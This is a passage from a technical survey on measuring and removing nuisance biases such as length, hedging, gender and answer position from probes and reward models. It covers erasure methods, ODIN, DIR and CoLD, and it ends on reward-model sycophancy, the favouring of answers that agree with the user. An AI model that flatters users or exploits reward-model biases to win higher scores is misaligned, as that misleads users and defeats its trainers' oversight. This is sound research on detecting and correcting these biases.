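Changing only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the other class for some of the most accurate readouts. Accuracy did not reliably predict this sensitivity, and the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings.

The last two rows suggest that the readouts learned this dependence from their training data. In natural reviews, negation is more common in negative reviews, while first-person words are about equally common in both kinds. When both were equally predictive in the training data, the readouts relied more on first-person words. When target and nuisance were unrelated in the training data, the average effect nearly disappeared on the biographies and product reviews. On the restaurant reviews with Qwen, the typical readout had an average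 effect of only 0.07, but 0.25 when the direction of each change was ignored, because food edits still moved individual scores in directions that partly cancelled out.

Klein also tested erasure. Before fitting a logistic regression, he deleted the directions in which the nuisance groups' average vectors differed within each target class. On the biographies, this reduced the effect of gender edits on Qwen's readout from 0.22 to 0.07, with equivalent AUROC. The effect for first-person words fell from 0.17 to 0.07. Part of the remaining gender effect may arise because swapping a person's pronouns and first name does not move the vector in quite the same direction as the average difference between men's and women's biographies.

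A developer without edited texts can still choose a less sensitive readout. Klein selected the readout with the highest AUROC on cases where target and nuisance disagreed. On the restaurant reviews with Qwen, this gave an effect of 0.54, compared with 0.69 for the readout chosen by ordinary AUROC. Including the erased readouts among the candidates lowered the effect to 0.34. This criterion works as a stress test but does not prove validity, since a score of −N would also be perfect on those cases.

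The size of the measured effects depends on the quality of the edits. For the restaurant reviews, 94 per cent of the accepted edits matched the human labels, but the judges also rejected half of the edits that matched, so the accepted edits may be unrepresentative. Two other language models marked 12 to 22 per cent of a sample of accepted negation edits as wrong. Replacing "not good" with "bad", for example, removes a negation but may also strengthen the opinion. The synonym placebos were smaller changes than the human rewrites of restaurant reviews, so they do not show how much an irrelevant rewrite as large as the human ones would change the score.

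Klein stresses that these results concern what a readout tracks in the text, not what the language model computes with it. The distinction matters less for a debiased model whose kept head is itself a linear readout, such as the quality head in *ODIN*, because the readout's score is the model's output.

### Erasing the nuisance inside the model

Some nuisances are hard to edit in the input. Nobody can remove the grammar from a sentence and leave the rest intact. Amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, edits the model's internal vectors instead:

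1. Train a linear probe to confirm that the property is readable.
2. Erase the property from the vectors, pass them to the rest of the model, and measure how much its performance falls.
3. Delete the same number of random directions from the original vectors, and measure that fall too.
4. Add the property's true value to the erased vectors, retrain the layers that follow, and check whether performance recovers.

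The third step controls for the damage that any deletion causes. The fourth restores the erased property to check whether its loss caused the damage. If the damage came from losing something else, restoring the property should not repair it.

Elazar and colleagues applied INLP (repeated projection) to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. The word was visible in the input in the main test, so accuracy started at about 94 per cent. Erasing part of speech, labelled with 12 tags, reduced accuracy to 61.9 per cent, while deleting random directions reduced it only to 89.7 per cent. A probe could detect the beginning of a phrase with 85.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.3 per cent for guessing, but erasing this information did not reduce word prediction accuracy at all. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with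 the effect of erasure. Elazar and colleagues caution that the model may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

The comparison with random directions fails when the eraser deletes too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with three erasers. For each class, mean projection deletes the direction from the average vector of the rest to that class's average vector. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after each deletion, in per cent. Accuracy before deletion was 94.1 per cent.

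| Eraser | Grammatical role: erased / random | Detailed part of speech: erased / random | Broad part of speech: erased / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| *LEACE* | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

For grammatical role, INLP applied 779 projections to vectors with 768 dimensions. Both the targeted and the random version destroyed nearly everything, and the random one did more damage. For all three properties, the other two erasers affected word prediction more than random deletions did, and they deleted at most 45 directions. They also make the model's reliance on grammar look much smaller, since erasing grammatical role lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points with these methods, compared with 85 with INLP.

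A successful comparison with random directions still leaves some doubt about whether the model uses the property. Twelve random directions out of 768 contain, on average, only 1.6 per cent of a vector's variance, and the directions that separate parts of speech probably contain more. The comparison shows that the deleted directions matter more than average ones, but they may matter because of something correlated with the property. Restoring the true labels addresses this only partly. In the original experiment, it raised accuracy for the 12 tags to 97.3 per cent, higher than before the erasure. But Elazar and colleagues found that adding the labels and retraining improved even the unedited model by 3 to 4 points, so part of the recovery is unrelated to repairing the damage.

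If erasing a nuisance has no effect, the model may still be using it, because a linear eraser leaves nonlinear traces that later layers can use. If the nuisance is correlated with the target, erasing it may also damage a head that never used it, as Kumar and colleagues found.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both kinds of failure. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the property it targets, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They check this with validation probes, which they train on separate data where the properties are unrelated. If a probe gives a two-valued property the probabilities p and 1 − p after the intervention, then

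- completeness for erasure = 1 − 2·|p − ½|
- completeness for a swap = the probability of the new value

Selectivity measures how little an intervention changes a validation probe's probabilities for another property. It is 1 minus the ratio of the actual change to the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low.

The tests used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. Each intervention targeted the number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", and was meant to preserve the number of "keys". The table shows each method at its most reliable setting in the last layer. AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers but moves the vector to the other side of their boundaries instead of deleting the directions. The gradient methods move the vector until a neural probe predicts the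 other value.

| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (swap) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient methods (swap) | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| INLP (erasure) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (erasure) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable in every layer. The gradient methods were best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was best in the last three. More reliable interventions generally also changed BERT's behaviour more. Before any intervention, BERT gave the correct verb form the higher probability 98.6 per cent of the time. AlterRep reduced this figure almost to zero at most of its settings, so the form that matched the swapped number nearly always had the higher probability. This is strong evidence that BERT uses the encoded number, because merely damaging the vector would probably leave accuracy nearer to 50 per cent.

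The low completeness of the erasure methods is harder to interpret. Suppose an eraser moves every vector to the same point, and the validation probe labels that point plural with certainty. The vectors then contain no information about number, but p is 1 and completeness is zero. Canby and colleagues raise the related concern that the probes were trained on nothing like an erased vector, because every subject in an English sentence has a number. They conclude that swaps test use better than erasure does. They did not include *LEACE* in their comparison. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) later applied the same measures to Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Pythia 70M, and reports perfect completeness for a new method.

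### Swapping the nuisance part of a vector

A swap can also test whether a supposed nuisance subspace contains only the nuisance. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, treated a sentence's wording as the nuisance and its meaning as what the model should preserve. For each of 1,400 sentences, they collected paraphrases and sentences with a different meaning. They then looked for directions v with a high ratio

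vᵀS_m v / vᵀS_p v

where S_m describes how the vector varies when the meaning changes, and S_p how it varies across paraphrases. Up to 32 such directions form the invariant part of the vector, and everything orthogonal to them forms the nuisance part.

In nine language models, the experiment replaced one part of a sentence's vector with the same part of another sentence's vector, then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-word probabilities before and after the replacement. The table gives the range across models.

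| Part replaced | Donor is a paraphrase | Donor has a different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant part | 0.03–0.05 | 0.34–0.43 |
| Nuisance part | 0.12–0.15 | 0.11–0.14 |

The invariant part behaves as intended, since replacing it changes the output much more when the replacement comes from an input with a different meaning. But replacing the nuisance part with a paraphrase's nuisance part changes the output about three times as much as replacing the invariant part. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the nuisance part probably still contains some information about meaning, even though the two parts are orthogonal by construction.

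The change could have other causes. The nuisance part contains all but a few dozen of the vector's dimensions, so replacing it is a far larger edit than replacing the rest. Wording can also legitimately affect which word comes next, and some of the paraphrases turned questions into statements. The experiment therefore shows that the output depends on the supposed nuisance part, but not how much of that dependence comes from meaning. Whatever the cause, a developer could not delete this part and expect the model to behave as before.

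### Retraining only the last layer

The third kind of test changes the head instead of the input or the vector. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network normally, discard its final layer and freeze the rest, which serves as the encoder. They then fit a new linear layer to a small dataset in which every combination of target and nuisance is equally common. Because the encoder doesn't change, any improvement must come from how the new layer weights the encoder's features.

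One of Kirichenko and colleagues' tests used pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training data, 95 per cent of waterbirds appeared over water and 95 per cent of landbirds over land. Retraining raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. In recognising blond hair, with gender as the nuisance, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. In natural language inference, with negation words as the nuisance, it rose from 65.9 to 74.7 per cent. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the original networks had learned the relevant features but gave the nuisance too much weight in the last layer.

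*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that most of the benefit of group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst-performing group, came from a better last layer. The features it learned were not significantly better than those from ordinary training. A debiased network's good predictions may therefore be weak evidence about its encoder.

Retraining the last layer cannot supply features that the encoder lacks. Image classifiers tend to judge by texture, and a standard one followed shape in only 21.4 per cent of images where shape and texture conflicted. A new last layer trained on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4 per cent. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023)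 found that retrained models remained susceptible to the nuisance on realistic medical data. Holstege and colleagues describe last-layer methods as sometimes insufficient but often remarkably effective, and note that most need labels for the nuisance.

The same procedure can show whether a model later built on a debiased encoder would use the nuisance again. The auditor freezes the encoder and trains a new head on data in which the nuisance predicts the target. If the bias returns, the debiasing depended on the old head.

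Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, retrained the last layers of debiased models that predicted professions from biographies. For each profession, they calculated how much more often the model predicted it correctly for women than for men, then correlated this gap with the share of women in the profession. The correlation was 0.76 without debiasing. Training on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession reduced it to 0.32, but retraining only the last layer raised it to 0.70. This rise was partly predictable from a probe, which could extract gender almost as easily after debiasing as before, with a compression of 3.57 compared with 4.12.

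Some improvements survived retraining the last layer. Orgad and colleagues measured how much the true professions of men and women differed when the model made the same prediction. Balanced training reduced this measure from 9.45 to 1.22, and it was still 1.32 after retraining. In another task, the model had to decide which person a pronoun referred to. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training texts reduced the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 to 2.3 points. Retraining the last layer raised the gap to 3.7 points, still below the 6.1 points for a model without debiasing, so this method had changed more than the last layer.

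## Reward models trained with a length head or bias expert that is then dropped

Developers have applied most of these methods to reward models, usually to stop them from favouring long responses. The component they keep outputs a score and is trained on comparisons between responses, which affects how the bias arises and how to measure it.

### How preference training produces a length bias

A reward model r gives a number to each response y to a prompt x. It learns from pairs in which a rater preferred one response, y_w, to another, y_l. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to relate scores to choices, gives this preference the probability

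σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead raises the chance to 88 per cent. The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves it unchanged.

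In the test data for *ODIN*, raters preferred the longer response in 66 per cent of pairs. A model that used only which response was longer could therefore be right 66 per cent of the time, and would minimise its loss by scoring the longer response ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66, points higher. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80 per cent of preferred responses are longer, a model can reach 80 per cent accuracy by counting tokens.

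Liu and colleagues also prove that it is not always possible to determine from preference data whether length matters in itself. Suppose that quality q and length ℓ, suitably scaled, are equal for every training response. The scores 2q and q + ℓ are then identical on the training data, but only the second increases when a response is padded. Quality and length are not perfectly correlated in real data, and the scores can differ on pairs with a good short response and a poor long one, but such pairs may be rare.

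A length bias can also appear when the training data do not obviously favour long responses. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on a dataset in which the preferred responses were shorter on average (623 tokens including the prompt, against 707 for the rejected ones). Its scores still had a correlation of 0.533 with length on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models. They blame the Bradley–Terry objective for picking up such simple patterns. Another possible cause is that they started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose earlier training had already used human preferences. The better responses in the test set may also have been longer.

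### The losses in ODIN

*ODIN* starts from Vicuna-7B, a language model already trained to follow instructions. It trains all the weights on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with human rankings of the replies. Each training step has four parts:

1. The two heads return a quality score r_Q = w_Q·z and a length score r_L = w_L·z.
2. The ranking loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with r_Q + r_L as the score.
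3. The length loss is |ρ(r_Q, ℓ)| − ρ(r_L, ℓ), where ρ is the Pearson correlation across the batch and ℓ is the number of tokens in the response. The total loss includes this expression once for the preferred responses and once for the rejected ones.
4. The orthogonality loss is |w_Q·w_L|.

Setting w_Q to zero would satisfy both penalties on the quality head. To prevent this, *ODIN* uses weight normalisation, which represents each weight vector as a direction and a separate magnitude. After training, the developer discards r_L and uses r_Q alone.

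Adding the two scores multiplies the odds that each head gives to the preferred response, so the ranking loss trains a product of experts with a shared encoder. The length head can fit the part of the preference that length predicts, which leaves the rest for the quality head to fit. The length loss acts directly on the heads' outputs, while the orthogonality loss acts only on their weights, and heads with orthogonal weights can still have correlated outputs when the features are correlated.

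The length loss reaches its minimum, −1, when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with length. At that minimum, the shared features must encode length. *ODIN* evaluates the scores and the policies trained on them but reports no probe of the shared features, so its results concern only whether the quality head uses length.

On test data, the quality score's correlation with length was −0.03. Its rank correlation with length, which the training did not penalise, was 0.008, compared with 0.422 for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy at predicting the raters' choices fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent.

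### Two explanations for the remaining accuracy gap

Accuracy still depends heavily on which response was longer, even though these correlations suggest that the length bias is almost gone. The table gives accuracy for pairs in which the preferred response was longer and for pairs in which it was shorter. The last column is an estimate of how often the model scores the longer response higher, calculated from the other two columns and the 66 per cent of pairs in which the preferred response was longer. All figures are percentages.

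| Reward model | Accuracy, preferred response longer | Accuracy, preferred response shorter | Longer response scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8 | 39.3 | 78 |
| *ODIN* without the orthogonality loss | 83.3 | 44.8 | 74 |
| *ODIN* | 82.4 | 45.4 | 73 |

The gap between the two accuracies shrank from 47.5 to 37.0 points, and most of this reduction occurred without the orthogonality loss. When raters preferred the shorter response, the quality head still scored the longer one higher more than half the time. It scored the longer response higher in about 73 per cent of all pairs, more often than raters preferred it.

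One explanation is that the quality head still rewards length. The other is that longer responses in this dataset are often better, for example because they are more complete. A model that scored only content could then show the same pattern.

Suppose that the longer response has better content in 80 per cent of pairs, and raters choose the better content 75 per cent of the time, whichever response is longer. A model that always identifies the better content and ignores length would agree with the raters as follows:

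- Raters prefer the longer response in 65 per cent of pairs: 60 per cent where it is better and 5 per cent where they make a mistake. The model is right in 60 of these 65, or 92 per cent.
- Raters prefer the shorter response in 35 per cent of pairs: 15 per cent where it is better and 20 per cent where they make a mistake. The model agrees in 15 of these 35, or 43 per cent.

This model has a gap of 49 points and favours the longer response in 80 per cent of pairs, although changing only the length would never change its score. The accuracy gap therefore cannot distinguish residual length bias from a preference for real quality that correlates with length. To separate them, an auditor would have to change a response's length while keeping its content the same, and control for other changes with a method such as the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues use.

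### Why a pooled correlation can be zero

Under either explanation, it may seem odd that a score with almost no correlation with length should favour the longer response so often. One possible reason is that the correlation pools responses to different prompts. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| Prompt | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 4 | 2.5 |

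For each prompt, the longer response scores one point more. But the correlation across all four responses is exactly zero. The pooled covariance is the sum of two parts:

pooled covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance between prompt averages

Within each prompt, the covariance between length and score is 0.25. From prompt A to prompt B, the average length rises from 1.5 to 3.5 and the average score falls from 2.5 to 2, so the covariance between the prompt averages is −0.25. This cancels the preference for length within each prompt, and the overall covariance is zero.

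Training could produce this cancellation without raising the ranking loss, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves that loss unchanged. A reward model can thus reduce its pooled correlation with length by lowering all the scores by the same amount for prompts that tend to receive long answers, without changing which answer it prefers. The length loss in *ODIN* does little to prevent this because it computes separate correlations for preferred and rejected responses, so it mostly compares responses to different prompts.

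The published figures do not show whether this happened. It is also possible that the longer response usually wins by a small margin and sometimes loses by a large one, which would keep the correlation near zero even within prompts. An auditor could check by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before computing the correlation. This within-prompt correlation is also more relevant to a policy, which chooses among responses to the same prompt.

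Liu and colleagues describe the decorrelation in *ODIN* as necessary for length to have no effect of its own on the preference. But it is necessary only if quality is unrelated to length. If better answers tend to be longer, a score that measured quality perfectly would correlate with length, and penalizing that correlation would make the score less accurate.

### A separate bias expert

Before *ODIN*, *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) applied a product of experts to reward models. The main expert is a language model with 7 billion parameters. The bias expert has 560 million and a higher learning rate, because small models trained at high rates tend to learn simpler patterns. Random noise added to the bias expert's word vectors obscures the meaning of the text but not its length. The two experts train together, but only the main expert scores responses during reinforcement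 learning.

The experts have separate encoders, so the main expert's features aren't trained to encode length, as they would be with a length head. But the bias expert receives no length labels, so it may learn something other than length. In a comparison of BLOOMZ models, the bias expert's accuracy rose from 56.4 per cent with 560 million parameters to 66.7 per cent with 7.1 billion. The main expert was never more than one percentage point more accurate. On a test set from the same source, the longer response was preferred in only 58 per cent of pairs, so the largest bias expert had probably learned much more than length. Some of what it learned may have been real quality, which the product of experts would then discourage the main expert from learning.

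The published loss also differs from the product of experts for classifiers. It combines the scores as

r̂ = softmax(log r_main + log r_bias)

and then uses r̂ as the score in the Bradley–Terry loss. If the softmax runs over the two responses, each r̂ is already a probability, and the loss applies σ to the difference between these probabilities. When raters prefer a response 60 per cent of the time, the best joint prediction is then 70 per cent, and from about 73 per cent upwards it is 100 per cent. Since the joint prediction is no longer calibrated, even a calibrated bias expert would not leave the main expert with exactly the remaining evidence.

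Shen and colleagues measured the correlation between score and length for three base models:

| Base model | Pearson correlation, ordinary reward model | Pearson correlation, main expert |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The correlation fell by 16 to 24 per cent of its original value. Shen and colleagues accept that their method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it. They also measured accuracy and the quality and length of the policies' responses, but did not probe the main expert's representation.

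### Fitting a curve to the length bias

A penalty on the Pearson correlation with length misses curved relationships. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore train a small network to learn the shape of the bias:

1. They train an ordinary reward model, which acquires a length bias.
2. They freeze it and train the small network, which receives only the response's length, to produce outputs as correlated as possible with the rewards.
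3. They alternate between the two, switching every eight steps. The reward model minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus the absolute correlation between its rewards and the small network's outputs, while the small network keeps adapting to the changed rewards.

The small network is then dropped. The method resembles adversarial training, except that the adversary predicts the reward from the nuisance instead of the nuisance from the representation. On one model, the fitted reward rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly.

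The function of length most correlated with the reward is the average reward at each length. With a fitting network that learned this function exactly, the penalty would be zero only if the average reward were the same at every length. This condition rules out the earlier example in which the reward is the square of the length, but the average is still taken across prompts. Suppose responses of lengths 1 and 2 to one prompt receive rewards of 2 and 3, and responses of lengths 2 and 3 to another prompt receive rewards of 1 and 2. The average reward is 2 at every length, so the penalty is zero, even though the longer response to each prompt receives one point more than the shorter one.

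Zhao and colleagues compared their method with a fixed penalty per token and with their own run of *ODIN*. Raters preferred the longer response in 58 per cent of the test pairs. All figures are percentages, and those in the last column are again estimates.

| Base model | Reward model | Accuracy, preferred response longer | Accuracy, preferred response shorter | Longer response scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
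| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 65 |
| | Length penalty | 79.8 | 59.0 | 63 |
| | *ODIN* | 78.6 | 59.5 | 63 |
| | Bias fitting | 73.6 | 65.7 | 57 |
| Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 80.9 | 47.6 | 69 |
| | Length penalty | 79.4 | 51.8 | 66 |
| | *ODIN* | 76.8 | 56.7 | 63 |
| | Bias fitting | 69.1 | 66.4 | 54 |

Bias fitting nearly closed the gap on Gemma, and overall accuracy stayed within about a point of the ordinary model's on both. Zhao and colleagues take the more even accuracies as evidence that the reward model no longer relies on a shortcut. That interpretation is right if the raters' preference for long answers was mostly bias. But if longer answers were often better, a model that judged content correctly would have a gap, and closing it would require giving good long answers lower rewards. They acknowledge that human preferences may not be independent of length, because people often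 want detail and sometimes ask for it. Their main experiments test the rewards and the responses selected with them, not whether the reward model's representation still encodes length.

### Reducing information in the hidden states

DIR, the method of Li and colleagues, acts on the representation itself. Its classifier predicts whether the preferred response was the longer one from Δh, the difference between the encoder's final vectors for the two responses. The reward model trains to lower this estimate of the information in Δh:

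average of log q(true label | Δh) − average of log q(label from a random pair | Δh)

Here q is the probability that the classifier assigns. If the classifier were perfect, the estimate would be an upper bound on the mutual information. But a classifier that ignored Δh would give an estimate of zero, however much information Δh contained. As in adversarial training, the reward model can therefore lower the estimate by making the classifier fail. Li and colleagues update the classifier repeatedly to keep it accurate and drop it after training.

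If DIR succeeded completely, Δh would have the same distribution whether the preferred response is longer or shorter. The reward is a linear function of the final vector, so the difference between the two rewards is a linear function of Δh. Its distribution, and therefore accuracy, would also be the same in both cases. Like bias fitting, DIR thus aims to close the accuracy gap, including any part of it that reflects real quality.

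Even complete success could leave length readable from the vector of a single response. Suppose one coordinate stores the length for half the prompts and minus the length for the other half, and a second coordinate is 1 for the first half and −1 for the second. Multiplying the two coordinates gives the length of any response. Both responses to a prompt have the same second coordinate, so it cancels in Δh. The difference in the first coordinate is positive as often as negative, whichever response is longer, so its sign does not help the classifier identify the longer one. A reward head that used the first coordinate would favour long answers to half the prompts and short answers to the rest.

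DIR lowered the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench only from 0.533 to 0.468. This was the lowest correlation among the methods compared, but length could still account for 22 per cent of the variance in reward, down from 28 per cent. Li and colleagues did not train a new probe on the final hidden states, so it is unclear how much of the remaining correlation comes from information that the classifier missed.

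Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 47.9 to 64.4 per cent, but reduced it on the easy part from 88.9 to 74.9 per cent. Li and colleagues explain that simple heuristics often suffice on the easy examples. Accuracy also dropped significantly on another benchmark, RewardBench, which they call over-correction.

DIR did better on nuisances that the researchers had planted. In one test, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to responses in 80 per cent of the training data, placing it in the preferred response 70 per cent of the time. Adding the phrase to the rejected responses in the test data reduced an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 86.4 to 79.7 per cent, but DIR's only from 87.2 to 86.2 per cent. In another test, an ordinary model preferred responses in bold type 89.0 per cent of the time, while DIR did so 51.2 per cent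 of the time.

The test with the added phrase changes the nuisance itself, so it is better evidence of whether the model uses the nuisance than the length correlation is. The contrast with length also makes sense, because the added phrase is unrelated to answer quality and a model can ignore it without losing anything useful, whereas removing length may also remove signs of a thorough answer.

### CoLD, which keeps its bias estimator

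CoLD, from Zheng and colleagues, applies to process reward models, which score each step of a solution. It trains a 7-billion-parameter reward model alongside a 0.5-billion-parameter bias estimator. It randomly replaces tokens in the estimator's input with others that have nearby vocabulary IDs, which disrupts the meaning but preserves the number of tokens. Training fits r·σ(b) to labels of whether each step is correct, where r is the reward model's score and b is the estimator's output. It also penalises correlation between r and length, and rewards correlation between b and length.

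Unlike the other methods, CoLD still uses the estimator when it scores a step:

final score = r·σ(b) − c·σ(b) − αℓ = (r − c)·σ(b) − αℓ

The developer chooses c and α, and ℓ is the number of tokens in the step. The factored form shows that the effect of the second term depends on r, although Zheng and colleagues present the term as subtracting the bias. A larger b lowers the final score when r is less than c but raises it when r is greater than c. Appearing verbose therefore raises the score of a highly rated step unless the fixed penalty αℓ outweighs the increase.

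To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues lengthened solution steps by repeating them or having a language model expand the wording. In a manual check of 300 expanded sentences, 95.3 per cent were judged to have kept their meaning. Ordinary reward models scored the longer versions higher, while with CoLD the score distributions for the original and longer versions were much more similar. This is direct evidence that the complete system depends less on length.

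They also used the scores to choose among 16 solutions to each problem, half of which were lengthened versions. On 500 mathematics problems with solutions by Llama 3 70B, CoLD raised the accuracy of the chosen solutions from 44.8 to 49.2 per cent and reduced their average length by 44 per cent. Without the fixed penalty αℓ, accuracy was 48.2 per cent and the reduction in length only 11 per cent. On these problems, the penalty therefore accounted for most of the shortening but only about a quarter of the gain in accuracy.

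These comparisons do not include the jointly trained reward model on its own, which is what a developer would use after dropping the estimator. Training penalises that model's correlation with length, but trains it to predict correctness only in combination with the estimator. Its accuracy and length bias when used alone would need a separate test.

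## Removing bias from the activations a reward model reads

*ODIN*, DIR and CoLD all train a new reward model. A developer who already has one can instead apply concept erasure, which means looking for the nuisance in the model's activations (its internal vectors) and deleting it before the model computes a score. The nuisance predictor is then a direction or a set of neurons estimated from examples, and the trained weights don't change.

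### Deleting a direction just before the reward head

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this on five reward models. Three come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and start from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth, from AllenAI, also starts from Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is an older, weaker model that uses the text encoder DeBERTa. The method has four steps:

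1. Collect pairs of responses that differ in the nuisance, such as a direct answer and the same answer with a hedge.
2. Take the vector h that the final layer produces at the last token of each response.
3. Subtract one group's average vector from the other's and scale the difference to length 1, which gives a direction p.
4. For every new response, replace h with h − (p·h)p and compute the reward from the result.

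With a linear reward head, the new reward is

w·(h − (p·h)p) = (w − (w·p)p)·h

Deleting the direction from the vector therefore gives the same scores as changing the head's weights and leaving the vector alone. In effect, the method uses a different head, as *ODIN* does, and the layers below still encode the nuisance. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit the head's weights directly with nearly the same formula and choose which biases to correct on each new dataset.

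The new weights have no component along p, so both groups receive the same average reward on the examples used to find p. Each question contributes a response to both groups, so differences between questions cancel, unlike in the pooled correlation that *ODIN* penalises. But only the averages are guaranteed to be equal, so the reward can still favour one group on some questions and the other group on others.

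### Length, hedging and answer position

For the length test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school maths problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. It then expanded each correct solution to about 477 words. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before | After | Verbose correct solution, before | After |
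|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

Only the DeBERTa model showed the usual bias towards longer text. It could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so its 83.7 per cent accuracy came from this bias, and deletion reduced its accuracy to chance. The four newer models had the opposite bias, and their accuracy was 7.5 to 25 points lower when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Deletion narrowed these gaps to between 3 and 6.4 points, though the change for Skywork Llama was not statistically significant.

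The verbose solutions may differ in more than length, because a small model's expansions can add mistakes or clutter that deserve a lower score. Results on RewardBench 2, a broader test set, complicate the claim that the newer models penalise length. The rank correlation between their rewards and length was already positive (0.27 to 0.47), and deleting the length direction raised it by 0.01 to 0.07. Fein and colleagues think the increase corrects an excessive penalty. This is plausible if the penalty found in maths also applies elsewhere, but the correlation cannot confirm it because it mixes length with quality. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07, as intended.

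To test hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers from four sets of questions. Hedging only the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After deletion, the average change for each model ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Some useful information survived the deletion. On MMLU exam questions, Skywork Llama had almost always scored the direct version of an answer above the hedged one, whether or not it could identify the correct answer. After deletion, it scored the direct version higher 65.4 per cent of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 33.7 per cent of the time when it could not.

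A related test added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured whether the label with the highest reward correlated with the model's own accuracy. For Skywork Qwen 8B, deleting the full component raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the two Llama-based models, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 and from 0.27 to 0.10, while deleting only half of the component gave 0.35 and 0.33. The deleted directions in those two models evidently carried information about correctness.

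Answer position gave the weakest results. In multiple-choice questions, Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer through positions A to D and calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across positions. Averaged over the four question sets, this standard deviation fell from 22.3 to 6.4 points for the DeBERTa model, but only from 7.0 to 6.3 for the other four models.

Deleting the directions for several biases together reduced average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent, and no deletion lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.3 points. The formal test only ruled out a loss of 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of reward differences. In one Skywork model, deleting the hedging direction shrank the average reward difference between chosen and rejected responses from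 20.2 to 5.2. A smaller difference can matter in reinforcement learning, which usually weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model.

These results concern the reward model's output. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated the method by using the rewards to select responses, and the method kept its benefit on four of the five models.

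### Sycophancy

Reward models can also favour responses that agree with the user, a bias called sycophancy. In this test, the user's message ended with "I think the answer is" and a suggestion. The direction p separated answers that agreed with the suggestion from answers that did not. Fein and colleagues measured two rates:

- The caving rate is how often a wrong suggestion misled the reward model on questions it could otherwise answer.
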